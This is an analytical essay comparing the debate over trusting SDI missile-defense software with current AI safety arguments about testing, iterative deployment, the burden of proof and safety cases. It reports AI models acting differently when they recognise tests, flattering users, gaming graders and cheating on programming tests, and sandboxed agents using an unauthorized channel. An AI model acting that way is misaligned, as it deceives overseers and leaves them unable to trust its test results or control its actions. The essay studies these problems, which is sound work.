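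Test statistics can mislead because a simulator omits the enemy's surprise or because an AI model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Missile defense software processes simulated data the same way as real data unless its programmers make it do otherwise, so if the simulator includes the right attack, the software's response is good evidence of what it would do in a war. An AI model's response may be misleading even when the testers choose exactly the right situation. A red team can add an attack that the simulator lacks, but adding more situations does not help if the model recognizes all of them as tests.

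Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90 percent of tests. Then only 1,000 of 10,000 passed tests provide evidence about its behavior in real use, and the rule of three's upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the model recognizes every test, the results provide no bound.

AI developers have a remedy that the SDIO lacked, which is to change what happens inside the model during a test. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of the internal activity associated with recognizing artificial situations. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, though Anthropic still judged it better behaved than its predecessors. Tim Hua, Andrew Qin and colleagues checked a similar technique in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025). They trained a model to write a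 certain kind of programming note during tests but not in real use, which gave them a known difference to look for. When they suppressed its recognition of tests, it behaved much more as it would in real use. This is encouraging, but a developer examining an ordinary model would have no known difference to check, and so could not tell whether the technique had removed all of the model's suspicion that it was being tested or only the part that was easy to find.

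Tests can also be built from real conversations. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described taking past ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and having a new model write the next reply. These tests are hard to distinguish from real use because almost everything in them comes from it. They work best for ordinary misbehavior, which is common in past conversations. They are less useful for new abilities or new kinds of attack, which conversations with earlier models won't include.

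## Incremental deployment and learning from use

Simulations and red teams could not find every fault in a missile defense before a war, so the Eastport Study Group also planned for faults that engineers would find later. It wanted the SDIO to begin with prototypes, deploy the defense in stages, and keep replacing the software as long as the system was in service. This reply comes closer than the others to Parnas's own view. "Software systems become trustworthy after real use, not before", he wrote in a 1987 letter that the Office of Technology Assessment quotes. AI developers now give much the same reason for releasing models step by step.

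### A defense that would never be finished

The panel thought that software researchers and practitioners wrongly pictured projects as a "waterfall diagram", in which work flows in one direction from requirements through design and coding to testing and delivery. In practice, each step can send people back to an earlier one, and the panel thought experience in operation could too. It therefore wanted contractors to write every prototype so that it could grow into the deployed system, even though many would not. That would keep contractors from putting off the hard problems and let the SDIO judge a project by how far it still had to go.

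The panel intended its open interfaces to make later changes easier. It expected many changes, because nobody could predict Soviet countermeasures with much confidence and new sensors often surprise the people who first use them. Open interfaces are good practice, but they solve only part of the problem. A new sensor can report ten warheads to the battle-management computers through a standard interface even when the objects it detected are not warheads.

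The panel quoted a rule of thumb that maintenance accounts for 70 percent of a software system's cost. It expected the missile defense system to need more than ordinary maintenance, with new versions at regular intervals, each reusing much of the last. It wanted engineers to design and test every new version as carefully as the first, and admitted that researchers had done little work on tools for modifying software.

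This approach has some historical support. OTA describes NASA programs that worked out which way a satellite was pointing. Each had 50,000 to 125,000 lines and had to work when needed, and engineers produced it in about 18 months by modifying an earlier satellite's program. American air and missile defenses also developed gradually, usually with one or two new components at a time. The M-9 gun director, a wartime ancestor of SAFEGUARD, eventually achieved a 90 percent success rate against German V-1 flying bombs. The gunners could learn from their misses because Germany launched thousands of V-1s, but the last few systems in that line were never used in battle.

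### The SDIO's three phases

By 1987 the SDIO planned for a future president and Congress to decide in the early 1990s whether to develop the first phase, while research on the later phases continued. As OTA describes it, the first phase would put hundreds of satellites into orbit, each with about ten small interceptor rockets, and add thousands of interceptors on the ground. The SDIO roughly estimated its cost at $75 billion to $150 billion. OTA expected the second phase to need thousands of interceptor satellites, 50 to 100 tracking satellites, and particle beams to help tell warheads from decoys. In the third phase, lasers on the ground would fire at mirrors in orbit, which would direct the beams at rising missiles.

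Deployment in phases would let the government stop after any phase, and engineers would learn to run a large fleet of satellites before they had to run a larger one. Some of the software would also get the kind of use that Parnas trusted. The Eastport panel pointed out that early high-altitude sensors could give earlier warning of an attack than radars on the ground. These sensors would observe real rockets, since countries regularly launch satellites and test missiles, and engineers could check whether the software had detected and tracked each launch correctly.

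A good record in the first phase would be weak evidence about the rest of the software, because the second phase would add new tasks. First-phase satellites would fire at boosters and buses, and leave the objects in midcourse to ground-based interceptors. Second-phase computers would have to track hundreds of thousands of objects and assign weapons to them, and the programs for this were the most likely to fail.

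The plan also assumed that the later phases would be ready in time. The SDIO was prepared to commit to the first phase with only a "partial understanding" of the second. OTA pointed out that the Soviet Union could respond with missiles whose engines burned out sooner, leaving the interceptors less time to reach them, and that the first phase might lose much of its value before it was complete. Deploying it in the mid-1990s would therefore take "an act of faith" that the third phase would prove feasible. Defense officials blamed many of the B-1B bomber's problems on a similar overlap, the decision to start production while research and development were still going on.

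Building the defense in stages also carried a risk that a telephone company does not face when it installs new exchanges one at a time. OTA warned that Soviet leaders who felt threatened by the satellites might attack them before the system was complete.

### Service without battle

If the software ran in orbit for ten years, or about 88,000 hours, without a failure, its chance of failing in the next half hour would be about 6 in a million by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. That figure holds only if the next half hour resembles the previous ten years. A nuclear attack would not resemble them, because the programs that assign weapons to thousands of targets would have run only in exercises with simulated data.

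In 2010 the Pentagon made it policy to deploy missile defenses that were "proven, cost-effective, and adaptable". Officials called a defense proven when it had done well on a test range. The Navy's SM-3 interceptor, for example, had succeeded in 19 of 23 attempts. Rebecca Slayton, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, criticized the policy in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*. Citing Parnas, she argued that software proven in one setting does not stay proven when people adapt it to another.

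Her best evidence is the Patriot, which the Army sent to Saudi Arabia and Israel for the 1991 Gulf War. It had intercepted six targets on a test range. In the war, Iraqi Scud missiles broke up and corkscrewed as they fell, which made them hard to hit. An analysis of video recordings concluded that the Patriot failed in at least 28 of 29 attempts, though the Army disputed the analysis.

The Patriot's software also had a fault that no test had exposed. The General Accounting Office traced it to the way the system kept time. The system counted tenths of a second, and one tenth has no exact form in binary, so the computer lost about 0.000000095 seconds with every tick. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel more than half a kilometer. The radar would then search for the missile in the wrong place. The designers had expected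 crews to run the system for only a few hours at a time, and every restart reset the error to zero. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia that had been running for more than 100 hours failed to intercept a Scud, which killed 28 Americans in their barracks.

By then, the Army already knew about the fault from the system's use. Israeli data had shown on 11 February that the radar's aim shifted after eight hours of continuous running, and programmers released a correction five days later. On 21 February the Army warned crews about very long running times, without saying how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, fifteen days after the Israeli data, which was fast for a change to a weapon's software but one day too late. A nuclear attack lasting half an hour would leave no time for such a correction, so any lesson from battle would have to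 come from an earlier attack.

Slayton goes a little too far in calling proven and adaptive defenses "a contradiction in terms". By the Army's count, an improved Patriot stopped nine of nine missiles in Iraq in 2003, so some lessons evidently carry over from one war to the next. But in the same war, Patriots shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen, partly because the software was poor at distinguishing friends from enemies. How well a good record predicts performance after a change depends on what changed, and people may not recognize that something as minor as leaving the machine on, as the crew did at Dhahran, is a change that matters.

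Regional missile defenses have seen much more combat since then. American destroyers first fired SM-3s in combat in April 2024, at Iranian missiles aimed at Israel. Engineers can study each attack and correct the software before the next one. The missiles carried conventional warheads, so the defenders could survive a few misses. The interceptors in Alaska and California that protect the United States from long-range nuclear missiles have never been used against an enemy missile.

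### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to plan a defense of the whole country, including interceptors in orbit, against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. In May he announced a design for the program, by then called Golden Dome. He expected it to take about three years, cost $175 billion and stop close to 100 percent of missiles. He presented it as the completion of the job Reagan had started 40 years earlier with SDI, but he did not address the dispute about SDI's software.

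The Pentagon's plan for building Golden Dome has a lot in common with the Eastport report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military would field the system in phases. In December 2025, the Missile Defense Agency awarded the first places on SHIELD, a contract worth up to $151 billion and meant to support the program. The agency called for rapid delivery, open systems architectures, digital engineering, and AI where plausible. The Eastport panel had recommended open architecture and regular new versions, and had told the SDIO not to expect AI alone to be enough.

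Open architecture and rapid delivery make it easier to correct a fault, but somebody first has to discover it. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, by Schmidt, Guertin and Robert, warns that the military can now field software faster than anyone can objectively assess it. Guertin used to direct the Pentagon's operational testing office. The paper cites a Defense Science Board study that found the gap between fielding and testing was widening. One of its examples is an update to the Navy's Aegis combat software that reached ships at sea in 2024. Such updates let the Navy respond quickly to a new threat, but each one can break something that used to work.

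Schmidt and colleagues recommend more automated testing and better simulations, with independent oversight of both. The Pentagon has since made independent oversight harder. In May 2025, the month of the Golden Dome announcement, Hegseth cut the staff of the operational testing office by about half, saying some of its work was redundant.

Parts of Golden Dome may get plenty of use. Its defenses against drones and cruise missiles will resemble systems that armies now use in combat, and they can improve through use as those systems do. The orbiting interceptors have the same problem as the SDI weapons. If Russia or China launched a large nuclear attack, it would be the first the software had ever handled.

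### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared malicious uses. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how people might abuse the models and how well software could detect their output. Once people had downloaded a model, OpenAI could not take it back and could only delay the next release.

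Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, turned this practice into a general strategy in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). He argued that people should gain experience with less powerful systems to avoid having only "one shot to get it right", which was the situation Parnas had described for SDI. He also thought that a slower transition to very powerful AI would be easier to make safe. He allowed that the dangers of deployment might someday outweigh the benefits, and said that OpenAI would change its plans if they did.

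OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) gives the fullest statement of the argument. It contrasts two views of how artificial general intelligence will arrive. If it arrives suddenly, people can only rehearse for that moment and treat today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to require. If it is one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, people can learn from each system how to make the next one safe. OpenAI wrote that it had moved from the first view to the second, in which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and gave the decision to hold back GPT-2 as an example of its earlier thinking.

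Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. The GPT-2 release supports him, since OpenAI released the model in stages and studied the results. His more important objection, as Fortune (2025) reported, was that the post tipped the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Developers have good reason to expect to learn from a release, but that does not settle what they should have to show beforehand.

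The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, praised the document's clarity but disagreed with several of its assumptions, including that AI will bring no abrupt changes. Steady progress can have abrupt effects. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and an AI agent must get every step right. An agent that succeeds at each step 80 percent of the time completes about 1 percent of attacks. At 90 percent per step, it completes 12 percent, and at 97 percent, more than half. A developer who tracked only completed attacks would see almost none until late in this progression, but one who measured success at each step would have some warning.

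OpenAI wrote that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also expected that some future models might be too risky for general release, in which case it might give them only to trusted users, or release something a model had made instead of the model itself.

In 2026, OpenAI put more weight on such limits. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work by itself for very long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions,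 and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, which is close to what Parnas believed about software.

In April 2026, Anthropic also released a model only to selected organizations. Claude Mythos Preview was very good at finding security flaws, and the limited release was meant to let these organizations repair important software before models with similar abilities became common.

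None of these OpenAI texts mentions SDI or Parnas. The 2025 document names aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles as models for its layers of safeguards. The arguments are similar, but nothing in these texts suggests that one influenced the other.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it should not have. Users posted examples in which it praised an absurd business idea and supported someone's decision to stop taking medication.

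In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained how this had happened. The automated test results had looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and the company released the model because of the good results with users. A likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes reward agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened another that had kept sycophancy in check.

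OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. By Sunday, 27 April, it had decided that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some new versions early, and treat problems with a model's behavior as reasons to block a release.

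This is good evidence for learning from use. Within days, the public exposed a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. The company also realized that many more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which it could hardly have discovered in a laboratory.

But researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had documented sycophancy in several companies' models in 2023, so OpenAI could have tested for it. User feedback probably helped to cause the problem, and that feedback then helped to hide it during the trial. People raised the alarm by comparing examples in public. A person who received flattering but bad advice in private might never have known, and restoring the old model did not undo what people had done on the new one's advice.

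### What learning from use requires

A rough calculation shows why this approach can work for a chatbot. Suppose that people use a system *N* times a day and that each use fails with probability *p*. Somebody notices and reports a fraction *d* of the failures, and the developer needs *t* days after the first report to correct the fault. The expected number of failures before the correction is then about

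1/*d* + *Npt*.

The first term counts the failures up to the first report, and the second counts those that happen while the developer corrects the fault. With a billion uses a day, one failure in 100,000 uses, one report for every 1,000 failures, and four days to correct the fault, the total is 1,000 + 40,000, or 41,000 failures. A company might reasonably accept that if each failure is a paragraph of bad advice, but nobody should if each is a death. In a missile defense, the first term alone is too large, because it can never be less than 1 and one failure could lose the war.

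So people must be able to see the failures, and each failure must do limited harm. Telephone callers notice when a line goes dead, but flattery is harder to recognize, and an AI agent may actively conceal what it is doing. The 1,200 OpenAI agents that were using an unauthorized channel in July 2026, for example, were supposed to be isolated. As *d* gets smaller, the first term grows without limit, and a developer who hears of no failures may wrongly conclude there are none. OpenAI's monitor for long tasks is meant to raise *d* without waiting for users to complain. It can also pause a session, which limits the harm.

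Developers must also be able to reverse the change. OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o because the model ran on its own computers. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, gives up this option, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A company that keeps the weights may still be unable to undo what the model does. One of the unwanted actions OpenAI described in 2026 was the publication of a research result outside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the result, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

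The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same, which is true only if later use resembles earlier use. It did not for the Patriot when crews ran it for days instead of hours, and the difference would have been much greater for SDI, where the later use was a nuclear war. AI may have a similar problem. A model that answers questions has few chances to do serious and lasting damage. A later model that runs a company's computers may have many, and millions of good answers do not show how it would use them. If a model behaves well only while it believes that people are watching or that misbehavior would not succeed, its early record does not show how it would behave later, just as the ten quiet years in orbit would not have shown how SDI would perform in a war.

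AI developers still have choices that the SDIO did not. They can increase a model's access gradually, first letting it read files, then change copies of them, and only later work on the originals. Each step resembles the next much more than peacetime resembles nuclear war. Gradual access is the best answer to the comparison with SDI, but it depends on developers taking small steps. It does not help with an action that is dangerous the first time a model can perform it.

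### Correction and the pace of progress

Developers also have to correct one model's failures before a much more capable model introduces new ones, and faster progress leaves them less time to do so.

Suppose a developer needs two months to find a serious failure, understand it, and build the correction into its training and tests. If progress became seven times as fast, its models would improve as much in those two months as they used to in 14 months. To keep its corrections from falling further behind its models, the developer would have to finish each one in about nine days. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update faster than that, but it had an older version to go back to. Finding out why a model misbehaves and training it not to usually takes longer.

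Developers might still be able to correct failures quickly enough if progress speeds up, because AI can also speed up the work of finding and fixing them. They can also delay the public release of a new model until they have dealt with the failures of the last one, although this gives little protection if the company's own staff are already using the new model for long tasks.

Still, faster progress makes it harder for correction to keep up, and Altman himself argued in 2023 that a slower transition would be safer. Developers could let outsiders check whether correction is keeping up by publishing, for each serious failure, the date they found it, the date they corrected it, and any more capable models they deployed in between.

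## Confidence that engineering will solve the problem

Supporters of SDI and of AI development have also relied on the belief that engineers will solve the remaining problems in time. This is broader than the claim that engineers are keeping up now, which could be checked against records of how quickly developers correct failures. In 1985, John McCarthy said that no principle of computer science ruled out reliable missile defense software. The Eastport Study Group went further and concluded that feasible designs existed, although in its chapter on software research it explained why nobody could predict success.

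### What software research could predict

The Eastport Study Group noted that nobody suggests powering beam weapons in orbit with perpetual-motion machines, because physics rules them out. Computer science has impossibility results too, but the panel said they place few strong limits on what people can build. It also wrote that "there are no laws or formulae" that accurately predict whether a large software project will succeed. The panel thought the SDIO's eventual judgment about which architecture was most feasible would be at least partly qualitative.

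This makes McCarthy's observation less encouraging than it sounds, because theory does not forbid the many projects that fail either.

The panel also explained why experiments could not supply the missing knowledge. Researchers could plan a series of experiments, each testing a definite hypothesis, to find out whether a certain laser could destroy missiles. Software researchers mostly built prototypes, which showed only that one professor and some students could make a small system with a certain property. The panel wrote that many well-known papers on programming languages and operating systems had "a distinct flavor of literary criticism". Large projects cost too much to repeat, and small ones may teach little about large ones. If a programmer fails with a new language, the cause may be the language, the task, or the programmer's inexperience or unwillingness to learn it.

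The lack of a theoretical barrier therefore does not show that the software can be built and trusted. Someone also has to show that a team could write it with the methods and time available, and that people could find out beforehand whether the team had succeeded. Other large systems are some evidence for the first point. Beyond that, the panel had its design principles and its members' judgment. The members were able people and their judgment is evidence, but Parnas had at least as much relevant experience and disagreed. By the panel's own account, no calculation or experiment could show who was right.

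### Who has to prove what

When nobody can settle a question, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. McCarthy in effect wanted the critics to prove that the software was impossible, which nobody could do because the field has no laws that would establish it. Parnas wanted the supporters to show that people could trust the software. Neither rule suits every decision, because mistakes do much more harm in some decisions than in others.

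Suppose a country gains *B* by relying on a defense that works and loses *L* by relying on one that fails. If the chance of failure is *p*, relying on the defense is worthwhile on average only if (1 − *p*)*B* is greater than *pL*, so *p* must be less than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the loss is 999 times the gain, *p* must be below 1 in 1,000, the figure that the Office of Technology Assessment used to illustrate trustworthiness. A government that only pays for research risks little besides money, so a modest chance of success may be enough to justify the research, even if the same evidence doesn't justify relying on the defense.

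Parnas objected even to the research. Several people had told him they knew the software was impossible but wanted the project to continue because it might fund good science. He asked whether that was honest, since Americans were paying for the hope of a defense. He was right to ask, because the lower standard for research applies only if the people paying know they may get only research.

For AI, the clearest statement about the burden of proof comes from Jan Leike, an optimist about alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Leike led alignment research at OpenAI before he moved to Anthropic in 2024. In a December 2022 essay, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, he wrote that the burden is "always on showing that a new system is sufficiently aligned", and that developers cannot shift it by asking others to show that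 the situation has changed since the last system. Under this rule, a developer cannot treat a new model as safe merely because the previous one behaved well and nobody has found a relevant difference.

The rule does not specify who decides whether the developer has met the burden. At present the developer usually decides, and it also profits from the release.

### Yann LeCun's comparison with jet engines

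Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks and then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a simple version of the argument from engineering in TIME's *Yann LeCun* (2023). It has four premises:

1. *Nobody will build a superintelligent system and just turn it on.* LeCun compared this fear to imagining that in 1960 a company would build the first transatlantic jet, skip the tests and put a thousand people on board.
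2. *Engineers made jets extremely safe.* It took them decades of careful work and fine-tuning.
3. *It is easier to imagine failures than to prevent them.* Anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, but only experts can design a reliable one, so a list of frightening scenarios is weak evidence that the experts will fail.
4. *AI is the same kind of problem.* Engineers have not solved it because they do not yet have a good design for a superintelligent system.

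The third premise is a fair warning to critics, but it did not apply to Parnas, because he was an expert on the kind of system he was criticizing and his reasons held for any design.

The second premise leaves out that engineers learned to make jets safe partly through fatal accidents. TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that trial and error in aviation had killed thousands of passengers. The first jet airliner, Britain's de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke apart in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators put another Comet in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate flights until the metal cracked from fatigue. De Havilland had tested part of a cabin for fatigue, and it had survived some 16,000 simulated flights. But engineers had overloaded that section in an earlier test, which unintentionally made the metal more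 resistant to fatigue.

The company had tested the Comet, but the test was misleading. It learned this because the crashes were limited disasters, and airlines could ground the remaining Comets while investigators studied the wreckage. AI developers can learn in the same way from many kinds of failure, but not from one that leaves people unable to shut the system down. LeCun thought such a failure very unlikely. He may be right, but his claim is about AI systems, and the history of jets is not evidence for it.

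LeCun also suggested that engineers hard-wire objectives into a system so that it could not produce an output that violated its guardrails. He said that writing the guardrails would be somewhat like writing laws for people. This is less reassuring than he intended, because people find loopholes in laws, and legislators often close them only after somebody has done harm. The leading companies also went on to build a different kind of system. Their language models learn how to behave from training, and nothing in their construction guarantees that they will follow a rule. LeCun regarded language models as an "off-ramp" from the road to intelligent machines, so his confidence was mostly about a different kind of AI.

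Engineers have sometimes made systems very safe by refusing to use a technology. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, credits the absence of accidental nuclear detonations largely to simple mechanical safeguards and to designers who kept software out of them. She argues that AI should not be used in the command of nuclear weapons, because nobody can give adequate assurance that it will work. A good safety record in one part of engineering may therefore be a reason for caution about AI.

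### Jan Leike's evidence

Leike's optimism depends more on measurements. In his 2022 essay he gave five reasons for it:

- AI had developed in a favorable direction. Researchers had once expected to train powerful agents from scratch in games, and such agents would have known little about human values. Language models learn a great deal about them from text.
- He had a modest goal. People need only align a system that is good enough to do further alignment research better than they can.
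- Evaluating a piece of work is easier than producing it.
- Researchers could measure their progress and improve step by step.
- Language models would become capable enough to do useful alignment research.

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, he said that he thought the approach was "pretty likely going to work".

The third reason matters most for the comparison with SDI, because Parnas had argued almost the reverse. He allowed that a team might write missile defense software that worked, but objected that nobody could know it worked. Evaluation is easier than production when a quick check exists. Finding the factors of a number may be very hard, for example, but anyone can multiply them to confirm the answer. Evaluation is harder than production when the only conclusive check is one that nobody can run, such as a nuclear war.

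Alignment research probably has some of each. Suppose that AI systems propose 1,000 ideas for making AI safe and 10 of them are good. A reviewer who accepts 90 percent of the good ideas and 10 percent of the bad ones will accept 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones, so only about 8 percent of the accepted ideas are good. A second reviewer with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent, would raise that to about 45 percent. If the same bad ideas fool both reviewers, the share stays near 8 percent. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever good ideas are rare.)

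Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) reports progress, and its subtitle adds that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". Early in 2025, newer models trained heavily by trial and error were cheating on programming tests and lying, which made him nervous enough to write an internal memo about it at Anthropic. A year later he thought the memo "didn't age well", because simple corrections to the training had been so effective.

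Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI model runs a scenario meant to make the model under test misbehave and another model judges the result. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025. Misbehavior like that in the blackmail experiments fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. Leike called the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

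He also considered whether the models behaved well only because they recognized the audits. Anthropic had found a set of training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to suspect a test. When researchers removed it, the model suspected tests much less often and also misbehaved less. This is good evidence that the improvement in that model was real, but not that later models had improved too, and Apollo Research soon ran into the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6.

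Leike acknowledged that his evidence came from models whose output researchers can still read and understand, and he wrote that the hard problem begins when they no longer can. His colleague Evan Hubinger made a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), where he judged most current models to be "pretty well aligned". Leike hopes people can avoid facing the hard problem directly by building an AI researcher about as good as themselves, checking its work while they can still understand it, and letting it work out how to align something smarter.

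That plan requires people to recognize good research. Leike reported little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", where success is a matter of judgment, even though his group had worked on them for much of 2025. He suggested working around weak judgment by having models try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. A reader commented on the essay that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that copies of one model would lose this protection. Replication by those copies would catch careless errors but miss any mistake they all share.

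### "AI is easy to control"

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in their essay *AI is easy to control* (2023) that developers have a large advantage. First, they can read and change every number inside a model, which no parent or employer can do with a human brain. Second, they can copy a model, reset it, and observe it in as many invented situations as they like. Third, human values must be fairly simple, since children learn them, and they appear throughout the text that models learn from, so models should learn them early, before becoming dangerous. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, quotes them as calling this "a tail risk worth considering" in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

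The first premise is true, but SDI's programmers would also have had full access to their software, in languages designed for people to read. Parnas argued that someone who can read every line of a large program still cannot foresee everything it will do, and a neural network is harder to read than a program. Nate Soares made this objection in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), writing that there is "a huge gap" between having a model's weights and understanding them. He thought researchers could probably close the gap eventually, but might learn to make models more capable before they learned to make them safe.

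Access still helps developers change behavior they do not fully understand. Training corrected much of the cheating that worried Leike in 2025. Copying and resetting a model also help, though less if the model can distinguish tests from real use. The premise about values has held up well in one respect, since current models can usually identify what most people would consider right, although they can still act otherwise.

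Even if all three premises are right, the conclusion is less reassuring than the title. A 1 percent chance of extinction is ten times OTA's illustrative figure for SDI and, with about 8 billion people alive, means 80 million expected deaths. By the formula above, taking a 1 percent risk has a positive expected value only if the loss is less than 99 times the gain. Most AI systems may be easy to control most of the time, but that does not show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

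These estimates also depend on what people do. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has written that political will for international coordination and large investments in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7 percent. He thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". A forecast that engineers will succeed can therefore become less accurate if companies and governments respond to it by trying less hard.

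### Paul Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training AI systems from human feedback. Forbes Australia reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He reasoned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

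His argument casts doubt on what Leike's evidence shows. Suppose that one model wants to help people and another has learned only to produce whatever its graders reward. Both will do well when the graders are watching and can judge the work. Improved audit scores would then show that training changes behavior in the audits, which both men would expect, but developers could not use the scores to tell the two models apart. Evidence from inside the model, like Anthropic's work on test recognition, is more useful because the two might differ there. A record of what models do when they have some reason to believe that nobody is checking is also more useful.

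Some evidence of that second kind had appeared in 2026, when OpenAI found that its model for long tasks was taking unwanted actions and investigators found the unauthorized channel between the company's sandboxed agents. These cases show that a model can do well on tests and still behave badly in use, but not that the models wanted control over people, and gaming a grade is far from a takeover. Christiano gave no number for "high", and nobody has a formula for this prediction, just as the Eastport panel had none for software projects.

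If developers have to show that a new system is safe enough, that uncertainty counts against them. Christiano then needs to show only that their evidence is compatible with a takeover, not that one will happen, and his point about graders does much to show this.

### Institutions and resilience

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a different position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organizations to change more slowly, and think this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow.

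They advise reforming institutions and making society more resilient, and they call resilience the most neglected defense. A bank that can quickly reverse fraudulent payments is safer whether or not anyone has aligned the AI that made them. This advice resembles the Eastport panel's decision to tolerate software errors because nobody could eliminate them. Unlike the panel, the three do not promise that engineers will make the system itself trustworthy.

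Resilience is a good answer to failures that society can notice and survive. SDI could not rely on it, since no reform of American institutions would have made the country resilient to thousands of nuclear warheads. Whether resilience is enough for AI depends on whether slow adoption limits the harm. A hospital may take years to let an AI system prescribe drugs, which gives regulators time to act, but an AI agent that breaks into computers can harm people who never adopted it. If Christiano is right about the next three years, most institutional reforms would also come too late.

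The three also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Leike had found the same difficulty with fuzzy tasks, so he and the three agree about where AI is weakest, even though they disagree a good deal about its future. Judging whether a powerful system is safe is one of these open-ended tasks.

### Safety cases

Engineers in some industries have to justify their confidence in a written safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches tests, analyses or records to each. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The burden of proof is on the operator, who has to make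 the case for a regulator to review.

A safety case for SDI might have begun with the claim that the defense would not fail catastrophically in its first battle. Under the panel's plan, that claim would have depended on at least three others: that each battle group works in tests, that the groups fail independently, and that the simulated attacks resemble a real one. Engineers could have collected a lot of evidence for the first. Officials reading the case would have seen that the other two had very little evidence, which was easy to miss in a 70-page report.

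Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a similar method for AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). A developer could argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls such as monitoring would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm. For very advanced systems, the developer might have to rely on the judgment of other AI systems that it has reason to trust. Of these arguments, inability is the easiest to test, but it no longer holds once models become capable enough.

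A safety case can also be a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and they wrote the document to confirm that belief. An AI company that has announced a release date will be under similar pressure to write a safety case that confirms its system is safe.

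*Probing the Improbable* (2010), by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, argues that a very low estimate of risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of disaster at 1 in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that its argument is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of disaster is 10 percent. The total risk is then about 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so looking for flaws would be more useful than refining the estimate.

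### The forecasts of 1985

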